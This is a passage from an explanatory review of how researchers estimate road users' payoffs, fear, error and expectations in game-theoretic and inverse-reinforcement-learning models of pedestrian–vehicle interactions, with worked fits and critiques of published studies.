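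Three simulated meetings show how this works. In the first, the car is 46 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 9.3 metres per second, so it is about 5 seconds away. The software rates a level-0 pedestrian as likely, predicts that they will cross, and slows the car. In the second, the car is 34 metres, or 3.6 seconds, away. The software predicts a level-1 pedestrian who will wait. The pedestrian waits, and the car hardly brakes. The third meeting starts like the second, but Dang programmed the pedestrian to cross regardless. The software lowers its estimate of the pedestrian's precision and brakes at about 3 metres per second squared.

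Braking is certainly the right response, but calling the pedestrian irrational is more doubtful, because low precision only means that the person did something with a low payoff in the model. A pedestrian who is late, or who knows that automated cars always stop, would get the same label. Dang took the starting conditions for 100 scenarios from a virtual-reality experiment with real drivers and pedestrians, and the software drove more smoothly than the human drivers had. But the simulated pedestrians followed the same kind of model as the car, so the results can't show whether real pedestrians reason in levels.

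Road users can also make mistakes because they misjudge other people's payoffs. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a human driver among automated cars who chooses the best action given their beliefs, but may be wrong about what the other cars are trying to achieve. A hypergame is a game in which each player has their own version of the payoffs. Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing game wrongly believes that the driver considers a collision only as bad as a 19-second delay. In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian then goes 25% of the time, the same as when facing distracted drivers who really did weigh collisions that way. A driver who doesn't know about the misunderstanding still goes 4% of the time. Collisions become five times as frequent, although both players calculate correctly from what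 they believe.

Chen and colleagues had automated cars estimate the human driver's goals from the path the driver took, and tested this in simulated lane changes on a motorway. The cars were given the place where the driver wanted to end up, which real cars would also have to estimate.

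## How are the payoff weights estimated from observed crossings and merges?

People can't say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a collision, so researchers usually infer the payoff weights from what road users did. They write a formula for the probability of each action, with the weights as unknowns, and then use maximum likelihood estimation to find the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

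### A fit by hand

Suppose an observer films 200 pedestrians at a kerb. For 100 of them the next car is 3 seconds away, and 20 go. For the other 100 it is 6 seconds away, and 80 go. In a logit model with a gap of *g* seconds, the probability of going is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bg*))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of going, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), equal *a* + *bg*. The log-odds are ln(20/80) = −1.39 at 3 seconds and +1.39 at 6 seconds. They rise by 2.77 over 3 seconds, so the slope *b* is about 0.92 per second and the intercept *a* is about −4.16. The log-odds are zero at 4.5 seconds, where half the pedestrians go and the typical pedestrian is indifferent.

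With two gaps and two unknowns, the curve passes through both points exactly. With a third gap, it usually can't pass through all three. The fitted curve predicts that 39% of pedestrians go when the gap is 4 seconds, so if the observer counted 50%, no values of *a* and *b* would match all three figures. The best compromise is the pair of values with the highest log-likelihood, which is found by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what each pedestrian did and adding these up. The total is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. For the original 200 pedestrians, the best weights score −100.1. A flatter curve with a slope of 0.5 and the same 4.5-second midpoint scores −107.4, and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of going scores −138.6.

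If the pedestrians decided independently, the standard error of the slope is 0.12, so slopes from about 0.7 to 1.2 are compatible with the data.

### Adding the driver

The hand fit treats the car as scenery. In a game, the pedestrian's payoff depends on what the driver will probably do, and the camera doesn't record that belief. The model has to supply it by assuming an equilibrium. In the crossing game under quantal response, the pedestrian's log-odds of going are

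λ × (4 − (*C* + 1)*q*),

where *C* is the pedestrian's collision cost, λ the precision parameter and *q* the driver's probability of going. But *q* depends on the pedestrian's probability of going, which depends on *C*. The search therefore needs an extra step:

1. Choose trial weights.
2. Solve for the equilibrium under those weights.
3. Use the equilibrium probabilities to compute the log-likelihood of the recorded actions.
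4. Change the weights a little and return to step 2, until the log-likelihood stops improving.

Suppose that in 100 meetings the pedestrian goes 30 times and the driver 32 times. Fix the driver's collision cost at 99 seconds and the precision at 0.03, since the data may not be able to determine everything at once. Three trial values for the pedestrian's cost then give:

| Pedestrian's collision cost | Pedestrian goes | Driver goes | Log-likelihood |
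|---|---|---|---|
| 79 s | 37% | 28% | −125.1 |
| 99 s | 30% | 32% | −123.8 |
| 199 s | 5% | 50% | −160.5 |

The data clearly rule out 199 seconds, but 100 meetings are too few to tell 79 from 99.

In real traffic every meeting has its own speeds and distances, so step 2 means solving a separate game for each meeting every time the weights change. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) did this in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* for 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. The players were the driver changing lanes and the driver behind in the new lane, and each either cooperated or didn't. The model had 216 payoff weights and 6 precision parameters. Because there were so many weights, Chung and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood equal to 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pulls a weight towards zero unless it improves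 the fit enough.

The model reproduced totals very well. In test sets of 2,291 lane changes, it predicted 1,342 cooperative lane-changers on average, compared with 1,347 observed. It was much less accurate for individual meetings. From the reported figures, it seems to have predicted both drivers' behaviour correctly in about 53% of cases, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common combination. Matching the totals is weak evidence for the payoffs, since a logit model with a free constant for each group would match them too.

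### Holding beliefs still for a moment

Expectation-maximisation avoids solving the whole game for each trial set of weights. It starts with a guess at how likely each player is to take each action. With the other player's probabilities fixed at this guess, the weights can be estimated with an ordinary logit fit. The new weights give new probabilities, which replace the guess, and the procedure repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

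In the example with 30 pedestrians and 32 drivers going, suppose the first guess is that drivers go half the time. The pedestrians' log-odds are ln(30/70) = −0.85, so

0.03 × (4 − 0.5(*C* + 1)) = −0.85,

which gives a collision cost of about 63 seconds. If pedestrians go 30% of the time, however, the model says that drivers go 32% of the time. Putting 0.32 in place of 0.5 and solving again gives a cost of between 99 and 100 seconds. Another round changes nothing, so the fit is finished.

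The procedure in the road models differs from standard expectation-maximisation, despite the name. The standard method handles missing data by averaging over their possible values, given the observed data, and no round can lower the likelihood. The road models instead replace beliefs with the model's own predictions. Economists call nearly the same procedure nested pseudo-likelihood, and it can lower the likelihood from one round to the next. It may also settle on different weights from different starting points, particularly in games with several equilibria.

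Lian and colleagues used this method for their left-turn game. They started with all actions equally likely and a precision of 2, and stopped when the probabilities changed by less than 0.01 or after 20 rounds. In each round, they kept the version of their neural network that was most accurate on the test data. The model's accuracy of nearly 79% on those data is therefore probably too high, because they had also used the data in choosing the weights.

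A safer check is to invent the weights, simulate players who follow them, and see whether the method recovers the weights. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) compared two maximum-likelihood methods this way, on artificial games of Chicken and on simulated traffic. One method assumes a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal such as a traffic light because none would gain by ignoring it. The other assumes that players keep adjusting to each other with logit responses. Choosing between the methods meant trading ease of interpretation and computation against realistic behaviour.

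### A crosswalk on a US campus

Zhang and Fricker (2022), in *Smart Interaction*, applied expectation-maximisation to 1,437 meetings filmed at Purdue University in Indiana, where signs told drivers to yield to pedestrians. The estimated payoffs, with distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, were:

| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0.245 × (walking speed)² × probability that the driver yields |
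| Pedestrian waits | 1.92 − 0.024 × distance to the car |
| Driver yields | −0.464 + 0.054 × distance to the crossing − 0.0003 × (distance)² |
| Driver keeps going | −1.072 + 0.057 × (car's speed)² × probability that the pedestrian waits |

These payoffs are in log-odds, not seconds. A faster walker gains more from crossing, and a faster driver gains more from continuing. Yielding is most attractive to a driver about 90 feet away. Zhang and Fricker also tested the pedestrian's sex and the number of people waiting, but dropped both because neither was statistically significant. Any effect of companions on the pedestrian was too small or too variable to detect.

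The table contains no large penalty for stepping out in front of a car that doesn't stop. Crossing is worth 0 in that case, and waiting is never worth more than 1.92. A logit model with these payoffs therefore predicts that at least 13% of pedestrians will cross, even if the car is one foot away and certain to keep going. Zhang and Fricker work through an example with a car 39 feet away at 28 feet per second, which will arrive in 1.4 seconds and almost certainly won't yield. They calculate a 31% chance that the pedestrian crosses, but the printed coefficients give 34%.

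The driver's payoffs have the same peculiarity. At average speeds and distances, yielding is worth 1.9 to the driver, getting through without a conflict 7.8, and a conflict −1.1. With these payoffs, the driver should keep going unless the pedestrian crosses more than about 67% of the time, compared with 5% in the crossing game. A conflict in this study only means that the pedestrian chose to cross and the driver didn't yield, after which somebody presumably stopped or stepped back. The weights therefore reflect how bad a misunderstanding is, and the data could hardly show how bad it is to be hit.

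The published matrix for the average case also contains an error. It lists the pedestrian's payoff for waiting as 1.49, but the coefficients and the average distance of 76 feet give 0.09. The error raises the threshold for how often the driver must yield before the pedestrian should cross from 3% to 54% of the time.

Zhang and Fricker used the model to calculate the probability of a conflict in each meeting, multiplying the probability that the pedestrian crosses by the probability that the driver doesn't yield. Changing distances by 10% affected this figure more than changing speeds by 10%. They suggest placing speed humps 40 to 50 feet before the crossing. As a check, they compared eight sets of observations and found fewer calculated conflicts where more drivers yielded. The calculation partly guarantees this result, because it includes the driver's probability of yielding.

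### Crossing on red in Hong Kong

In *A two-stage safety evaluation model for the red light running behaviour*, Zhu, Sze and colleagues (2021) used almost the same model for pedestrians who ignore a red signal. They filmed four crossings for eight hours each and found 1,051 offenders, 349 of whom encountered a car. They modelled each of these encounters twice, once with the pedestrian at the kerb and once with the pedestrian close to the car's path.

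| Term | At the kerb | Near the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| *Pedestrian's payoff for crossing* | | |
| Male | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Walking speed (per m/s) | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Car's speed (per m/s) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Time already waited (per second) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| *Driver's payoff for yielding* | | |
| Distance (per metre) | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Car's speed (per m/s) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Heavy vehicle | −0.24 | −0.58 |
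| Pedestrian's walking speed (per m/s) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Such weights are easier to interpret as ratios. At the kerb, being male has about the same effect as walking half a metre per second faster. A car that is 10 metres per second faster deters a pedestrian from crossing as much as having already waited 5 seconds longer.

The calculated probability of a conflict averaged 10.7% at the kerb and 11.6% near the car's path. Faster drivers were more inclined to yield in Hong Kong but less inclined to on the Purdue campus. Zhu and colleagues suggest that drivers yield at higher speeds because they have less margin for error. The situations also differ, since the Hong Kong drivers had the right of way and the Purdue drivers were supposed to yield.

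Zhu and colleagues attribute the negative weight on waiting to people becoming more cautious as they wait. This would support Kalantari and colleagues, who assumed that time matters less to people who have waited longer. But the same weight would appear if nobody's caution changed, because bold pedestrians leave the kerb early and the people still there after 30 seconds are mostly the cautious ones. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people through several waits. The sample also contains only people who crossed on red at some point, so its weights can help explain when an offender steps out, but not why other people wait for green.

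### Randomness in the observer's knowledge

In quantal response models, the players' choices are partly random, but Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, fitted a game in which drivers make no mistakes and only the researcher is uncertain about the payoffs. Each payoff has a part calculated from acceleration and a random part that stands for what the drivers know but the camera can't record. The drivers play a pure Nash equilibrium. The researcher calculates the probability that the random parts make a given outcome an equilibrium, and chooses the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable.

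This does not give a single answer when two outcomes are equilibria at once, as in the crossing game, so the study splits the probability between them in a proportion taken from the data. Some draws of the random parts leave no pure equilibrium, and the formula for simultaneous moves assigns those draws to no outcome. Neither problem arises if one driver moves first, because working backwards always gives a single answer.

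The model was fitted to 484 left turns filmed from the air in Shanghai. The version in which the driver going straight moves first did best, predicting 83% of outcomes correctly. This may reflect how the drivers behaved, but the version with a first mover also had an advantage because it made a prediction for every case.

### Learning a reward from a whole path

A pedestrian who starts, hesitates and then hurries makes a whole series of choices, which "go" or "wait" doesn't capture. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from the complete path. It gives each moment a reward and, in a common version, assumes that people choose paths with a probability proportional to

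e^(total reward along the path).

This is the logit rule again, with whole paths as the options. Suppose the total reward of a path is −0.4 for each second of delay and −1 for each unit of danger, and a pedestrian has three possible paths:

| Path | Delay | Danger | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0 s | 3 | −3.0 | 20% |
| Start, hesitate, go on | 2 s | 2 | −2.8 | 25% |
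| Let the car pass | 5 s | 0 | −2.0 | 55% |

The predicted average delay is 3.2 seconds and the predicted average danger is 1.1. The method compares these averages with those in the recorded paths. If real pedestrians lose less time and accept more danger than predicted, the method raises the weight on delay relative to danger and recalculates the probabilities. When the reward is a weighted sum like this one, the weights that make the averages match are also the maximum-likelihood weights.

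The rule assumes that people add up rewards to the end of the path. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. It uses data from 52 people who had 30 seconds to steer a figure across a simulated road, gaining points for progress and speed and losing points for collisions. The model has one reward and four planners, which add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps respectively and estimate the rest. Another network sets each planner's weight in each situation. The reward comes from training one network to tell human moves from the model's moves, while training the planners to make moves that it mistakes for human ones.

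On crossings left out of the fitting, the model's most probable action was correct 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard version that looks ahead without limit. The standard version underestimated how often people stood still by 15.5 percentage points, and limiting how far it looked ahead cut this error to 4.9 points. A network that copied people's moves without using a reward was correct 69% of the time. Good predictions therefore don't require a reward here, and the reward is useful for what it might explain.

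The learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road position and closeness to cars that the researchers examined, although participants stood still more often in six of them. In the model, standing still near cars is a means to a better result later, whereas inferring preferences directly from behaviour would suggest that people like doing it. But Kim and colleagues point out that many pairs of a reward and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour, so how the model separates the two depends on their assumptions. The cars are also part of the environment in this model and have no beliefs about the pedestrian, so there is no equilibrium to solve.

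### Film, simulators and questionnaires

Film shows how people act when the danger is real, but not what they feel. Zhang and Fricker treat a pedestrian's approach speed as a sign of aggressiveness, though someone who was late for a lecture would walk just as fast. Chung and colleagues used a program to sort drivers into two clusters by their movements, and labelled one cluster cooperative. The "cooperative" drivers behind a lane-changer slowed by 5 metres per second on average, while the others sped up by 1.5. A driver who braked because of a queue, rather than to let someone in, would probably be labelled cooperative too. Chung and colleagues accept that the labels are open to interpretation.

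Inattention is even harder to estimate. In the Purdue study, a meeting counted only if the driver was aware that the pedestrian wanted to cross, but one analyst coded the meetings from film, which doesn't show awareness. A driver looking at a phone would either be left out of the data or be recorded as choosing not to yield. The second error would make drivers seem less willing to yield than they are.

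In a simulator, researchers can set the car's speed and arrival time separately and question the people whose behaviour they model, as Kalantari and colleagues did to measure social value orientation. Kim and colleagues compared their fitted estimates of foresight with questionnaire answers. People whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but after allowing for people's task scores, the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Researchers can at least test a fitted value this way, which they can't do with film alone. The weakness of simulators is that a collision leads only to lost points or some embarrassment.

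*A Study on Pedestrian–Vehicle Conflict at Unsignalized Crosswalks Based on Game Theory* (2022) combined a questionnaire with film of three crossings in Beijing. About 70% of pedestrians said they felt nervous when crossing. The study also describes three stages of waiting, over which people become more anxious and more willing to take risks. But it didn't estimate a weight for nervousness. The researchers set the payoffs themselves, guided by their assessment of risk and delay, so the questionnaire answers influenced the payoffs only through the researchers' judgement.

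The study also miscalculates the expected payoff. It assumes that the chance of a wait ending within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/24), which gives 57% for 20 seconds, 75% for 33 seconds and 88% for 50 seconds. These figures are cumulative, but the study uses them as the probabilities of three separate stages, so they add up to 220%. A driver who passes in front of a crossing pedestrian gets −6, −8 or −9 depending on the stage, yet the study's expected payoff is −17.3, worse than any of the three. If 57% of pedestrians are in the first stage, 18% in the second and 25% in the third, the expected payoff is −7.1. With the study's figure, drivers would yield whenever the payoff for yielding was above −17.3, when the threshold should be −7.1.

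If researchers had both kinds of data on the same people, they could include nervousness in the fit like any other term. In the hand fit, they would add each pedestrian's answer to the log-odds alongside the gap and estimate a weight for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding attitude surveys to their model because they could not determine the pedestrians' reasons for crossing or the drivers' experience from film.

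## Can fear, error and expectation be told apart in the data?

In the worked example of a fit, 100 meetings were too few to tell a collision cost of 79 seconds from one of 99, but a longer recording would have been enough. More data can't answer some other questions, because two different explanations give every action the same probability. A parameter is identified if unlimited data could single out one value of it. Data from a single traffic setting usually can't identify fear, error and expectation separately.

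### Different minds, same behaviour

Under quantal response, the pedestrian's log-odds of going in the crossing game are λ × (4 − 100*q*), where λ is the precision. A pedestrian who minds delay and collisions half as much but has twice the precision has log-odds of 2λ × (2 − 50*q*), which is the same number, so researchers could not tell the two apart from any recording.

Modellers deal with this by fixing a unit. Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions*, set the weight on making progress to 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any choice. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that observers can recover both payoff weights and precision only if they know the overall size of the weights in advance. If they guess that size wrong, the estimated ratios between the weights are still about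 right. In the crossing game, measuring payoffs in seconds of delay also fixes the unit. Even then, a pedestrian who responds more strongly than another to every payoff may either care more or make fewer mistakes.

Even with the unit fixed, one proportion can't determine two unknowns. Suppose again that pedestrians go 30% of the time and drivers 32%, and that pedestrians know the drivers' rate. Each row of this table fits the pedestrians perfectly:

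| Precision (per second) | Pedestrian's collision cost | Pedestrians who would go if waiting took 10 s longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 s | 37% |
| 0.06 | 56 s | 44% |
| 0.1 | 38 s | 54% |

The last column assumes that drivers behave as before. The three explanations agree about the filmed crossing and disagree about a slower one.

A change in fear can similarly offset a change in expectation. A pedestrian who thinks the driver has a 10% chance of going, and who counts a collision as a loss of 40 seconds, expects to lose 4 seconds by stepping out. So does a pedestrian who thinks the chance is 20% and counts a collision as a loss of 20 seconds. At a precision of 0.03, their probabilities of going differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

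Equilibrium models hide this problem by assuming that beliefs are correct. If drivers actually go 5% of the time, such a model gives the second pedestrian a collision penalty of 83 seconds, about four times the true value. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions remain possible when several beliefs fit equally well, rather than choosing one of them.

In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer relax another assumption, that people know how error-prone others are. They let precision differ between players, and in one version players always underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. If the pedestrians in the first row of the table thought drivers chose at random, their collision cost would be 63 seconds instead of 100.

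An apparent error may instead reflect something the observer did not record. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists and computer scientists use the same logit formula for different reasons. In the economists' version, as in the model of left turns in Shanghai, people's choices look random only because the observer lacks information. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a car on Monday but waits for an identical one on Tuesday may have made a mistake, or may have been carrying a heavy bag on Tuesday that nobody coded from the film.

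### Does waiting make people cautious?

Suppose 100 people stand at a kerb. Half are bold and take any given gap with probability 60%, and half are cautious and take it with probability 20%. At the first gap, 40 people go. The remaining 60 are 20 bold and 40 cautious people, so 20 (12 bold and 8 cautious) go at the second gap. The share who go falls from 40% to a third, so people seem to grow more cautious as they wait, although no individual has changed. The same effect may be present in the Hong Kong data.

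If waiting makes everyone bolder, raising the probabilities at the second gap to 70% and 25%, then 24 of the remaining 60 go. This is 40% again, so waiting seems to have no effect.

This makes it less surprising that Wu and colleagues assumed that waiting makes people bolder, while Kalantari and colleagues assumed the opposite. People leaving the kerb early can't have affected the Leeds experiment, because everyone faced every trial. But the Leeds fit couldn't test the direction of the effect either. The formula makes the weight on time fall with waiting whenever δ is positive, and Kalantari and colleagues kept δ between 0 and 1. Even if waiting had made every participant bolder, the fitted δ could have dropped no lower than zero. The plain logit formula in the same comparison has a separate coefficient for waiting time, and its sign is a better guide to the direction of the effect.

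### Warning signs in the Leeds fit

Across the 32 pairs, the weight on time, *a*, and the multiplier for time when both go, *c*, had a moderate negative correlation. A likely reason is that the payoff matrix includes them only as a product when both players go, so 0.3 × 2 gives the same 0.6 as 0.4 × 1.5. The weight *a* also appears alone in other cells, so the two aren't fully interchangeable, but one can make up for much of a change in the other. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that setting one of them to a fixed value might help, but add that no theory supplies a value for either.

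Several fitted weights also sat at the edge of the range the researchers had allowed. They kept these ranges because wider ones led to a worse fit. But a wider range still includes the best weights from the narrow one, so its best possible fit can't be worse. If the fit did get worse, the search had failed to find the best weights.

Part of the trouble is that each pair's 40 meetings gave only ten proportions, one for each combination of crossing type and arrival time, and many of these were 0% or 100%. If a pedestrian went first at the zebra crossing every time, weights that make going first there even more attractive always fit those meetings slightly better, so the search for the best-fitting weights stops only at the edge of the allowed range.

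The pairs also shared one precision parameter, so if some pairs behaved more erratically than others, the difference had to show up in their payoff weights, where it looks like a difference in preferences. A pair's value of *a* is therefore a poor measure of how impatient those two people were.

### How little one game reveals

Quantal response equilibrium often fits laboratory behaviour well. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) examined how much a good fit means. They proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game, as long as players sometimes choose each action. This holds even if the errors must average zero and either be independent across a player's actions or have the same distribution for each action.

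In the crossing game, suppose drivers go 32% of the time and a collision counts as a loss of 99 seconds. Going is then 28 seconds worse for the pedestrian than waiting. If pedestrians still go 90% of the time, we can explain this with an error that averages zero: it makes going seem 30 seconds better nine times out of ten and 270 seconds worse the tenth time. If the collision loss were 199 seconds, errors of +70 and −630 seconds would produce the same 90%, so we cannot infer the size of the loss from that figure.

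The logit rule is much stricter because it requires people to choose the better action more often, so it rules out the 90% if the payoffs are known. Haile and colleagues regard their theorem as an objection to treating a good fit in one game as evidence for quantal response, not to quantal response itself. In most laboratory games the experimenter sets the payoffs, but researchers studying road users have to estimate them, and any wrong assumption about the errors biases those estimates.

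Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people do roughly what is best for them. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A pedestrian who always waits may fear cars and plan well, may want to be hit and always choose the worst way of achieving it, or may want nothing and simply stand there.

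According to Armstrong and Mindermann, choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably lead to the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both hardly changes that length, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these. More data wouldn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about what people want or how they reason.

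Traffic researchers can safely assume that people don't want to be hit, which rules out the strangest explanations of their behavior. It is harder to know what to assume when a pedestrian lets a gap pass that would have saved them 2 seconds. They may fear cars more than the model allows, or they may have misjudged the gap.

Later work examines when payoffs can be recovered at all. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that a payoff matrix of zeros is compatible with any Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching strategy. It therefore estimates the whole set of matrices that fit. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that, in competitive games between logit players, the unknown weights can be recovered if and only if the observed choices supply enough independent equations. By the same count, one setting of the crossing game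 supplies two equations, one for each player's log-odds, and so determines at most two weights.

Recording whole paths adds information, but not enough to identify a person's rewards uniquely. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a reward only up to an extra term that depends on the person's situation. Suppose that stepping into the road causes fear worth −2 units and getting back to either kerb brings relief worth +2 units. If the person simply adds up rewards, these feelings cancel out on every path from kerb to kerb. The person then chooses the same paths as they would without the feelings, so the fear can't be detected from where they walk.

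A good fit doesn't show that the interpretation is correct, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a logit model can fit any behaviour in which each action sometimes occurs. If people don't choose by the logit rule, the reward inferred from their behaviour may not be their own.

### Two habits that look like carelessness

With a precision of 0.1, the crossing game has one solution in which the driver usually goes first and another in which the pedestrian usually does. Suppose an observer films two equally busy crossings, one with each habit, and combines the recordings. In the combined recordings, pedestrians go about 30% of the time and drivers 31%. A precision of 0.03 at a single crossing gives almost the same rates, 30% and 32%, so the observer would conclude that people choose much less reliably than they do.

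The outcomes of individual meetings would reveal the mistake. Both players go in about 0.2% of the combined meetings, but in nearly 10% of meetings at a single crossing with a precision of 0.03. Haile and colleagues suggest a related test. If the players' hidden errors are independent of each other, their actions in repeated play of the same game should be too, but in the combined recordings the actions are clearly not independent.

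Estimation remains difficult even when the modeller knows there are several equilibria. Kalantari and colleagues note that Wu's matrix has no unique equilibrium. Anyone who fits it therefore has to add a rule for which equilibrium people play, and the estimated weights depend on that rule. People at a crossing can also switch from one equilibrium to another after the road layout changes. In a model that allows only one equilibrium, that switch would appear as a change in fear or impatience.

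### Varying stakes and opponents

A simulator experiment could distinguish between the pairs of precision and collision cost in the table. Researchers can program the car to go 32% of the time, lengthen the wait by 10 seconds and count how many pedestrians now go. If 44% do, the precision is 0.06 and the collision cost is 56 seconds. This works only if precision stays the same when the stakes change, which is doubtful. Haile and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which one fixed distribution of errors failed to fit behaviour under different payoffs.

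They propose the weaker assumption that a player's errors don't change when only the other player's payoffs do. Researchers could charge drivers for each second of delay and leave the pedestrians' payoffs alone. If drivers then go more often, pedestrians should go less often. A pedestrian who went more often would contradict quantal response with stable errors, whatever payoff they assign to a collision.

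The car's behaviour can also vary by design. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show that watching someone respond to one fixed strategy may never reveal enough about their reward to plan well against them, even with infinitely many observations. In the crossing game, the pedestrian's log-odds are

4λ − λ(*C* + 1)*q*,

where *C* is the collision cost. In front of a car that always yields, *q* is zero and only 4λ remains, which gives the precision. A car that sometimes goes then gives the cost.

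Bergerault and colleagues built an algorithm that chooses the most informative strategies. The loss from planning with the estimated reward falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. Their method assumes that the other player knows the strategy they are facing. Pedestrians would have to learn how often each car drives on, and until they did, their wrong beliefs would distort the estimates.

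Another option is to first measure precision, or how reliably people choose, in a separate task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses tasks with known rewards to estimate this reliability, or what people believe about the task. For example, a pedestrian could play a game for points before entering the simulator. The researcher would then have to assume that the pedestrian chooses as reliably at a kerb as in the game.

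### Asking, measuring and repeating

Researchers can separate fear from expectation by asking pedestrians how likely they think the driver is to go. If a pedestrian is indifferent between going and waiting and says 10%, their collision cost is 39 seconds. If they say 20%, it is 19 seconds. Researchers could also tell people the probability. If the two pedestrians with collision costs of 40 and 20 seconds both believe that the driver will go with probability 15%, going is worse than waiting by about 2 seconds for the first and better by about 1 second for the second. With either method, researchers don't have to assume that pedestrians' beliefs are correct. The question about beliefs has to come before the crossing, though, unlike the risk ratings in Ye and colleagues' study of automated trucks.

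Eye tracking shows whether a driver looked towards the pedestrian, which helps separate not noticing from not caring. Skin conductance or heart rate might register fear that is followed by relief, which can't be inferred from choices. But both also respond to effort and excitement, and neither provides a way to convert fear into an equivalent number of seconds of delay. None of the fitted games described so far uses these measures.

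The time people take to decide is easier to record. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) studied drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often, and their response time rose with the gap in seconds but not with the gap in metres. A model of fear or error therefore has to match both the choices and the response times, and a model that predicts the choices correctly for the wrong reason may fail to predict the times.

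Observing each person more than once makes it possible to separate differences between people from randomness in each person's choices. Suppose half of all pedestrians cross. Half of them might always cross while the other half never do, or everybody might cross half the time. With one observation per person, the two cases produce the same data. With two, half the people in the second case cross once and wait once, while nobody in the first case does. Repeated observations also solve the puzzle of the waiting crowd, if the experiment continues after people cross.

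### Removing parts of a model

Researchers can also test which parts of a model are needed to reproduce a set of known behaviours. Lin and colleagues took a first step by trying a range of weights instead of looking for the best ones. In their model, the pedestrian and the driver each have a weight on the discomfort of being on a collision course. They tried 100 values of each weight and found that whole regions of values gave realistic behaviour.

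The two people's weights were also hard to separate, because an observer who sees someone cross safely in a short gap can't tell whether the pedestrian was bold or the driver was careful. When the driver ignored collisions, a cautious pedestrian needed a gap of 3.96 seconds to cross safely. With a moderately cautious driver, 2.88 seconds was enough even for a pedestrian who ignored collisions, and with a very cautious driver, 2.16 seconds was enough.

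Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, took this approach much further. They started from five behaviours that earlier studies had established, and built a model from parts that they could switch on and off. In the basic version, a road user looks half a second ahead and values progress, comfort, obeying priority rules and not being on a collision course. The researchers first tested 36 versions without randomness, each with up to 100,000 combinations of parameter values, and then added different kinds of noise. The table shows what the successful versions needed:

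| Observed behaviour | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a yielding car | basic version |
| Pedestrian sets off before the yielding car has stopped | basic version |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary and stops early | looking further ahead, and anticipating how one's own actions affect the other |
| Driver speeds up to avoid giving way | the same two parts |
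| Pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding | noisy vision |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead gains nothing by braking hard, but one who looks further ahead can work out that braking harder will persuade the pedestrian to cross sooner, letting the driver get going again.

In the last row's model, errors in perception make pedestrians more cautious even though the collision cost hasn't changed, so error can look like fear. Pedestrians misjudge the car's arrival equally often in both directions, but a car that comes earlier than expected is much worse than one that comes later. For example, if danger is scored as the inverse of time to arrival, a car 3 seconds away scores 0.33. If it looks 2 seconds away half the time and 4 seconds away the other half, the average score is 0.375, the same as for a car about 2.7 seconds away. Adding noise to the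 values of the actions instead didn't make pedestrians more cautious, since they sped up as often as they slowed down.

Some simpler versions without noise also produced this hesitation, because the pedestrian was unsure what the driver intended. Noisy vision and uncertainty about the driver therefore explain the hesitation equally well. But none of those versions could make drivers stop early or speed up, so the two explanations could be told apart by requiring one model to produce all five behaviours.

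Markkula and colleagues then compared the more complex versions with 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed between virtual cars. When the second car yielded, some people crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. The only versions that predicted both groups were those in which the pedestrian combines noisy glimpses into a best estimate of the car's movement and acts only once enough evidence has built up. The simplest of these, without being fitted to the data, also predicted well who went first in the experiment with 32 pairs that Kalantari and colleagues used. However, the researchers left out parameter values that made road users get stuck.

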